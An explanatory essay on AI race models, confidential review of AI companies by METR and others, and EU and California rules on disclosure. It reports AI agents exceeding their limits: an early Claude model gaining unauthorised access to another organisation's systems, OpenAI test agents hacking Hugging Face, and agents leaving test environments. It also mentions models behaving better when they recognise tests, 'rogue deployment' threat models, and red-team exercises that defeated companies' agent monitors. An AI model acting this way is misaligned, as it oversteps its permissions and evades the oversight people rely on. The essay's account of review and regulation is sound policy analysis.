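Weak teams become somewhat more careful because their choices now matter even if they lose, but not enough to offset the moral hazard. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that if losers can cause disasters, governments should pay more attention to the most capable developers, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with them. To do this, governments would have to know which developers are the most capable.

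### Past races and an experiment

The 2023 version compares the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of secrecy or openness with a small or large gap.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Secret capabilities | South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race | The United States rushed to build missiles because it wrongly thought the Soviet Union was far ahead |
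| Known capabilities | The launch of Sputnik started the space race | Most countries accepted the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons |

These cases illustrate the model but can't test it, because they were chosen to fit it. They also differed in other ways, since countries that stayed out of the nuclear race received civilian technology in return and risked retaliation if they broke the treaty.

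The missile race is the most useful comparison for AI companies. The American air force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. The problem was partly secrecy and partly that nobody could check Khrushchev's boast, so a verified figure might have calmed the race, though another announcement would not have.

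*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a little experimental evidence, from the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round a player moved one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and unsafe moves increased the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Players took more risks after their opponent had done so. They also took more risks when behind and fewer when ahead, although the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses.

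These patterns emerged after the study's planned hypotheses had failed, so they need to be replicated. Players could also respond to each other's moves throughout, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been more careful without knowing those moves. It does suggest that developers who learn they are behind may not simply give up, although the hopeful argument for openness depends on them doing so.

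### When developers can respond to each other

In the models so far, each team chooses its safety level once. It can't slow down on condition that its rival does the same, so information about a rival is useful only for competing. Two papers from 2026 remove this restriction, and in both, transparency can make restraint possible.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Going further brings a company more profit but risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Once the danger is high enough, each would rather stop if the other does too. If each company can see at once that its rival has stopped, neither goes beyond that point. If it takes too long to find out, a company that stops will fall behind before its rival notices, so both may carry on until disaster is certain.

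Faster news doesn't always help companies stop early. Suppose each company thinks its rival might be reckless and never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can lead each company to wait for the other to stop first, so an agreement to stop early breaks down. Even faster news makes stopping early worthwhile again.

The second model concerns the gap between companies' internal AI models and their released ones. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. They can race or stay level with safety research. Each will hold back only if it expects the other to do so, and each threatens to race if it catches the other cheating.

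The threat is weaker if a company can hide its internal models. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a company can develop AI, and internal models stay hidden for six months. A company that secretly raced for those six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could react. The effect of this delay depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, the companies race however soon they learn of each other's progress.
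- If it is intermediate, they can hold back only if the delay is short enough.
- If it is high, they can hold back however long the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal research. This transparency would make cooperation possible, but in their model both companies could still race even with a short delay.

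These results show that the 2013 model's conclusion depends on teams being unable to make their restraint conditional, but they don't refute the model. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies supported slowing down together, so they at least say they want conditional restraint.

### Applying the models to evaluation results

All these models describe rivals learning about each other's strength or progress, so they apply best to results for internal AI systems, which rivals can't test for themselves. But an evaluation result may also reveal danger. The 2013 and GovAI models can't represent this directly, because every team in them already knows exactly how likely a disaster is at each safety level. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest in an extension that varies how much a disaster would harm the competitors. As the average harm rises, the competitors choose at least as much safety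 as before, whether or not they know each other's capabilities. If a published result convinced developers that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, it could make all of them more careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which most of the prize goes to whoever deploys first, while everyone bears the risk. Greater danger then widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy technology that does society more harm than good. A developer that expects its rival to deploy anyway gains little protection by waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, greater danger makes restraint easier, because each company can expect the other to hold back too. The effect of alarming results may therefore depend on whether developers believe their rivals would also slow down.

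Another gap is that no one outside the race can act on what they learn. In the earlier example of two bitter rivals with µ = 2, suppose a regulator could enforce a minimum safety level *f* once everyone's capabilities were public. The second team could no longer go below *f*, so the leader could choose a safety level of *f* + Δ, up to 1, without being overtaken. A minimum of only 0.12 would cut the average chance of disaster from 41.7 percent to about 33 percent, canceling the extra danger from revealing capabilities.

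The exact figure means little, and a real regulator would have to measure safety well and act in time. But the example shows that the 2013 result depends on nobody being able to intervene. Secrecy can make intervention less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing tends to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. The models leave out this effect because what everyone knows is fixed in advance.

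None of these papers estimates decisiveness or enmity from data on AI companies, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own. The models give a coherent reason to worry about telling close rivals exactly where they stand in the race. They give much less reason to withhold results from a regulator, which could enforce the same minimum safety level using evidence kept confidential from rivals.

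## What reviewers with confidential access find and may publish

Confidential review might catch a company's mistakes without speeding up its competitors. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from METR. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed all or part of four risk reports by Anthropic, assessed four companies together and investigated a serious incident at OpenAI.

### A survey of 16 employees

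In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. The models scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for those tests to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. On the key question, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it.

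METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains how Anthropic arrived at that result. Five of the 16 had first given an answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted them and later said that the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought an accurate summary would say that one participant had not answered and that the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50 percent.

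That was also the lowest answer anyone could give. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 45 percent, Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result, although 45 percent is not "very low". METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

METR judged that the evidence did not establish Anthropic's conclusion, and on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and because the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

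The months of public use that reassured METR came after Anthropic had released the model, so they could not have informed the decision to release it. An internal model has no such public record, and a reviewer would have to rely on its own tests and whatever the company provided. METR began its official review on March 6 and published it on May 8. By then Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

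### Which objections needed private access

METR wrote two versions of the May review. One covers Anthropic's report as it stood on April 27, and the other allows for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. Together they contain nine objections. METR called an objection significant if it cast real doubt on a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion.

| Objection | METR's rating | Could a reader of public documents have raised it? |
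|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not argue for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | Yes |
| AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it | Significant | Yes |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant | Yes, using METR's published research |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Yes |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which might have swayed them | Minor | Yes, because the model report mentioned the five first answers |
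| The lowest possible answer covered everything from 0 to 50 percent | Significant | No |
| The survey's title and wording hinted at the answer Anthropic expected | Minor | No |
| The survey specified "modest" improvements to the software, but the report left out that word | Minor | No |
| One person never answered the key question | Significant | No |

A careful reader with no special access could have raised five of the nine objections, including three of the five significant ones. Most of these five concern Anthropic's reasoning. The other four concern what Anthropic asked its staff and what they replied, and one of those four showed that a published statement was inaccurate.

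Anyone could have raised three of those four points if Anthropic had published the questionnaire. Only the missing answer required access to individual responses. Judging by the passages METR quotes, the questions would have been no use to an attacker and little use to a competitor.

Access also let METR set aside some suspicions that a public reader would still have had. METR had worried that employees might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in a follow-up conversation. It found no reason in Anthropic's account to think this had happened, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also described typical mistakes by Opus 4.6 and shared results from its internal monitoring, which METR counted as meaningful evidence of lower risk.

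### Redactions and omissions

Anthropic marks the redactions in its risk reports, so readers can see where it removed material, but not what it left out from the start.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and asked it to publish its opinion of the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redacted passages affected any of METR's disagreements.

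The redactions were small and mostly concerned how Anthropic trained its models. METR thought they were justified. Only two mattered to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with the reviewers, so readers knew what kind of evidence they were missing, even without the figure.

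METR had also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on. METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's replies.

By March 2026 Anthropic had written a similar report on Opus 4.6, with five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* concludes that publishing any of the redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. Four of the redactions were labeled "intellectual property protection". METR pointed out that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

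Judged by its redactions, the report was fairly open. But Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private, and some of the answers changed METR's opinion:

- Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR wanted to know why, and withdrew its objection when Anthropic explained. Readers did not get the explanation.
- Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. METR downgraded an objection from significant to minor after learning more about the results, but it also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks.
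- Anthropic had published worrying results from a test of whether the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task. It told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had unnoticed faults.

METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published these answers. It took the same approach in May, when Anthropic made no specific redactions for METR to comment on but relied heavily on unpublished evidence. A reader who counted only the redactions would have concluded that Anthropic was withholding very little.

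Private review can also hide a company's first mistakes. A draft of the October 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in response to the draft. The public got a better report without a list of what had been wrong with the earlier one. For the March review, METR (2026) published assessments of both the original and the revised report and explained the differences, as it did again in May. This lets readers judge how reliable a company's uncorrected work is.

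### What METR and Anthropic missed

METR's main worry in March was that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested and behave better as a result. METR also doubted that a small staff survey would reliably detect new dangerous abilities, and two months later it criticised the survey in detail. It still agreed in March that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident.

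In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test, not in public use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company did not discover this until August. Anthropic's first search for such cases had missed a set of transcripts, which it found while gathering material to share with METR.

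METR's remark in March was accurate, since it concerned the public version. But the case shows that a reviewer can take little reassurance from an absence of known incidents. It also shows that outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything, because Anthropic found the incident while preparing its evidence.

Reviewers can also test things that readers of a report cannot. In March 2026, METR published the results of an exercise in which a staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. A similar exercise at OpenAI followed in October, with help from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities.

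### Two versions of the August report

The clearest benefit of confidential access came in November 2026, when METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR had published a more limited review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For that review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and they called the review relatively lightweight. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the October review as questioning Anthropic's methods but affirming that the risk was low.

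METR had far more access for its November review, which covered automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

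Brinsa (2026) compares the two wordings in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but said it had not reached a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

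The public sentence was technically true, since the best estimate was just below 2. But it made an uncertain judgement look settled, on the question that Anthropic's threshold was meant to answer. Only someone who had seen both versions could have discovered this. METR was able to publish the comparison because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, let it stand.

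Anthropic redacted much more of METR's companion assessment, which examined how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for that assessment and held about fifteen interviews.

Even so, they were unsure of their estimate that the pace had doubled, and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Estimates based on benchmark scores alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The drop could mean Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' capabilities, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

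To choose between these explanations, an outsider might well need the evidence that Anthropic removed. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left the public relying on METR's judgement more than it should have to. A reviewer's conclusion is most useful when the evidence points clearly one way. Here it was a poor substitute for the evidence, because the experts who had seen everything were still unsure what it meant.

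### What METR agreed to

METR did the May review under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review, but did neither. METR could tell readers if Anthropic redacted anything. It could also say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have known to ask why if the review never appeared.

METR said in May that it wanted future companies to have only a right to redact. Jurkovic and colleagues still worked under a veto in October, because their arrangement predated Anthropic's new policy on independent evaluators. Anthropic again made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. Even an unused veto can lead reviewers to leave out points they expect the company to reject, and readers cannot tell from a published review whether that happened.

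The Frontier Risk Report had different terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the public report and saw a draft only a week before publication. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

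Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without anyone announcing it, so outsiders can't know whether a fifth company took part and then left. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any notice to readers.

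METR also disclosed its own compromises. It needs good working relationships with the companies, so it objected only to redactions it thought especially harmful. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

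METR's staff also can't fill these gaps informally, because METR instructs them to base any comments about AI companies on public information alone. That is a reasonable condition of access, but it means some of the best-informed people outside a company must withhold much of what they know.

El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR is funded by donations, raised $71 million in six months and refuses money from the companies it evaluates and from their employees. It does accept free use of the companies' models for its tests, and some of its staff used to work for those companies. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

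Reviewers probably depend on a company most for access, since it can decline to invite them back. One remedy is for someone other than management to commission the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, had the power to request an outside review of the August report. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that it had not.

### The Hugging Face investigation

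In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigated the agents' behaviour, working on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

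OpenAI set the period they could examine, from June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of which OpenAI had added. These questions left out:

- whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were adequate

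The agreed dates also excluded related incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI explained its choice of dates. Hugging Face's account supported the end date, but the investigators had no mandate to check the reason for the start date.

Answers to the excluded questions would help outsiders judge whether something similar could happen again. Even perfect answers to the seven agreed questions could not have shown that OpenAI was now safe, and the investigators did not suggest that they could.

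OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit, during which they worked from about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and had substantially revised their report. If they had published after the first visit, they would have described the incident from a much smaller and less representative sample.

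A reviewer may have full access to the evidence and still not have time to check it. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, which was too little time to read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

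OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It removed some figures and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to the company. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. At the top of the published report, they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

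The reviewers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they say they knew they might "incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions. They stood by their substantive findings.

Their fear was reasonable, since OpenAI had no obligation to invite them and a harsh report might have led the next company to refuse access. But readers can't tell where the investigators softened the emphasis, so they can't allow for it as they could for a marked redaction.

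### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted, at least with some evaluators.

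Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, as it normally did, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

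Neither reply fully contradicts what Reuters reported. Even a temporary right to approve a new evaluator's report is a form of editorial control. OpenAI's answer doesn't specify how much it would treat as confidential. Another person with experience of such negotiations told Reuters that what companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

The companies reasonably worried that an evaluator who works inside one developer could carry its methods to another. One proposal was to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which would protect secrets without giving a company any say over what the evaluators publish. Another was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, though that might also discourage staff from speaking openly to them.

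In a public letter in September, evaluators had asked for, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Later that month, leading AI executives signed the White House accord, which endorsed independent evaluation but settled none of these terms.

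On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

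These terms are much better than a right to redact anything non-public, which Anthropic still had over the assessment METR published three weeks later. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said the assessment was separate from the new arrangement. The heavy redactions in November therefore show what Anthropic might want to remove, but they aren't evidence that it broke its October promise.

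OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo, which would have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

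Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is better than a simple ban because readers can find out that OpenAI refused.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI would choose which employees Apollo could interview and would often approve the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

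### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers who can't read everything depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated the company's policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators.

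Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He feared that it would cut corners on safety in private if its staff no longer dared to talk to outsiders. OpenAI disputed the two researchers' account. It said that working closely with independent safety organisations was still core to its safety work, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

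The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since an employee could break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator too much. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the messages and the policies. Either way, employees who don't know how much they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. The evaluator would then miss problems that nobody had written down, and would have no way of knowing it.

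### When a favourable review means little

A simple calculation can show which terms are most damaging. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and a reviewer with full access judges nine out of ten correctly. Out of 100 models, the reviewer will clear 45 of the 50 safe ones and 5 of the 50 dangerous ones. So 5 of the 50 models with favourable reviews, or 10 percent, will be dangerous.

| What the company can do | Chance that a model with a favourable review is dangerous |
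|---|---|
| Nothing, because the reviewer publishes every verdict | 10% |
| Block an unfavourable review | 10% |
| Commission three independent reviews in secret and publish a favourable one | 21% |
| Put enough pressure on the reviewer to turn half of all unfavourable verdicts into favourable ones | 37% |
| Write the conclusion itself, or show the reviewer only evidence that would look the same for a dangerous model | 50% |

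A veto on its own doesn't make a favourable review less informative, because the company blocks only the unfavourable reviews and the same 50 favourable ones still appear. The veto does make a company's silence harder to interpret. If readers know that a review took place and it never appears, they can put the chance of danger at 90 percent. If only 10 companies in 100 commission a review and nobody knows which, the chance for a silent company is 52 percent, hardly more than for a company picked at random.

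This is why it mattered that METR could announce the May review in advance, and why the worst feature of the four-company report was that companies could withdraw without the public knowing. A company that disliked METR's findings could have left and looked just like one that had never taken part. The companies that stayed may also have been those with less to hide, so the results may not apply to the rest of the industry.

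A favourable review has no value when the company controls its conclusion or evidence. Anthropic's right to approve reports by new evaluators could have this effect if Anthropic used it to change their findings. Control over a review's scope can have the same effect less visibly. OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigation did not make the seven answers wrong, but a reader who took the report as a verdict on OpenAI's overall safety would have learned almost nothing about the excluded questions.

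Pressure on reviewers is harder to assess. METR has admitted to some, but nobody knows whether it changes many unfavourable judgements or almost none. METR agreed that the risk was low in all five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it may have been right each time. No one has yet seen what happens when METR tells Anthropic that a model is too dangerous. However, Anthropic has let METR publish the finding that a public risk report understated how fast the company was moving.

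## What governments are told and what they pass on to the public

A company can't dismiss a regulator the way it can decline to invite a private reviewer back. Governments can also force companies to hand over evidence, fine them or keep a model off the market. If companies gave governments full results in confidence, that might protect the public even if very little were published.

That would work only if the evidence reached officials in time and they had the power and the will to act on it. People outside the government would also need some way to notice if officials did nothing.

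### Why a company might tell a regulator more

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology. Companies that sign the Code agree to tell regulators how they plan to develop a model over the next six months and how its successors may differ. They must also report new architectures or training methods that materially change the risk. A rival could learn far more from these reports than from a test score. If companies had to publish them, they would probably make them vague, and regulators would lose their advance notice of these changes too.

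Companies may also admit more in private. Anthropic told METR confidentially that one of its own published experiments had methodological problems. Companies can admit such problems more easily when the news won't report them, as it did the blackmail test in 2025.

Security is another reason to keep some reports from the public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, withholds some because they "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". A report on a break-in might describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet. Confidentiality also lets a regulator enforce a minimum level of safety without showing either of two rival companies how close the other is.

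These are good reasons to keep laboratory steps, transcripts and training methods confidential, but much weaker reasons to hide whether a company filed a report or whether the regulator was satisfied with it. Neither fact would help an attacker, and a rival would learn little from them.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code. Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They may redact only what national security law requires them to. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it immediately explains why it considers the risk acceptable.

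For the imagined volunteer trial, the Code would divide the information like this:

| Part of the result | What the AI Office receives | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|
| The score | All the results, with comparisons to human performance where they apply | A high-level description |
| The method and elicitation | A description of the tasks, the scoring and how testers drew out the model's ability | Nothing specific |
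| The transcripts | At least five random samples from each relevant test, and more on request | Nothing |
| The reasoning | A detailed justification, including the safety margin and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | Nothing specific |
| Future models | An outline of how they may differ from current ones | Nothing |

The AI Office should therefore get details, such as sample questions, that Reed and colleagues could not find in any of the three model reports they scored.

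The public is entitled to much less than governments are. Companies have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk, and each company initially decides whether it is necessary. The company can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. It need not publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

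Outsiders can't easily tell how well the private half of this arrangement works. For example, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found few numerical thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. The AI Office may have seen more precise versions than the public has, or companies may be interpreting "measurable" loosely. Even following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the law, according to the Code's objectives, as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025).

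One part of the Code helps outsiders directly. After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't normally delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. This access would let outsiders repeat a pre-mitigation test, which they can't do through an ordinary account. But it comes too late to affect the release decision, and companies are exempt if the model qualifies as similarly safe.

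### What the Commission can do with the evidence

Since August 2, 2026, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the Commission can demand, which can include the model's weights, the systems that run it and everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission can also make a company switch off logs that would record what the testers did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the initial evidence points to a breach of the law.

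Anthropic agreed to give METR employee-level access, but the Commission can require such access. The Commission's experts must keep business secrets confidential, and it checks whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. During proceedings, the Commission can disclose information that a company considers secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company first has a week to object. If it does, the Commission must give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

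These powers are weakest for internal models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model got out of its test environment and affected the European market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

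Others read the law more broadly. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out that developers of the riskiest models must still assess the dangers of developing them and report serious incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the summer's incidents, in which AI agents left test environments and hacked other organisations, could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

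The Commission asked both companies for information in October and received their latest replies on November 24. In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but had imposed no penalty by then.

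According to KultureGeek, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected European companies. Under the Code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, but the questions suggest that this confidential channel had not given the Commission a complete account. The companies may have believed that the duty didn't cover models in testing, or that some incidents weren't serious enough to report. Alternatively, the Commission may have known the answers already and wanted them in a form it could use as evidence.

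### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 relies more on publication. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't specify how detailed these summaries must be, so for the imagined trial, a company might give both success rates or write only that the model offered novices limited help.

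Companies may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the original for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Concern about racing between AI developers is not a separate ground for redaction, though a company could often describe the same information as a trade secret.

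California's law doesn't require developers to give the state a confidential report on a released model's test results, so officials start with the same summary as the public. For models used internally, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. On a three-month schedule, a company that began using a stronger model internally just after filing could use it for three months before the state learned of it.

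Only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. SB 53 lets the state pass reports of incidents and employees' warnings to lawmakers, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries on internal models. The law also does not give the office power to test a model, demand the full results or stop a company from using the model.

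Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a company that fails to file a required document, breaks its own safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Spotting a misleading summary would usually require comparing it with the private evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. The law ensures that redacted passages are preserved in case the attorney general seeks them, but it doesn't give officials a reason to seek them.

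The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, compared with up to 3 percent in the EU. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.002 percent, so the fine would matter mainly because of the publicity.

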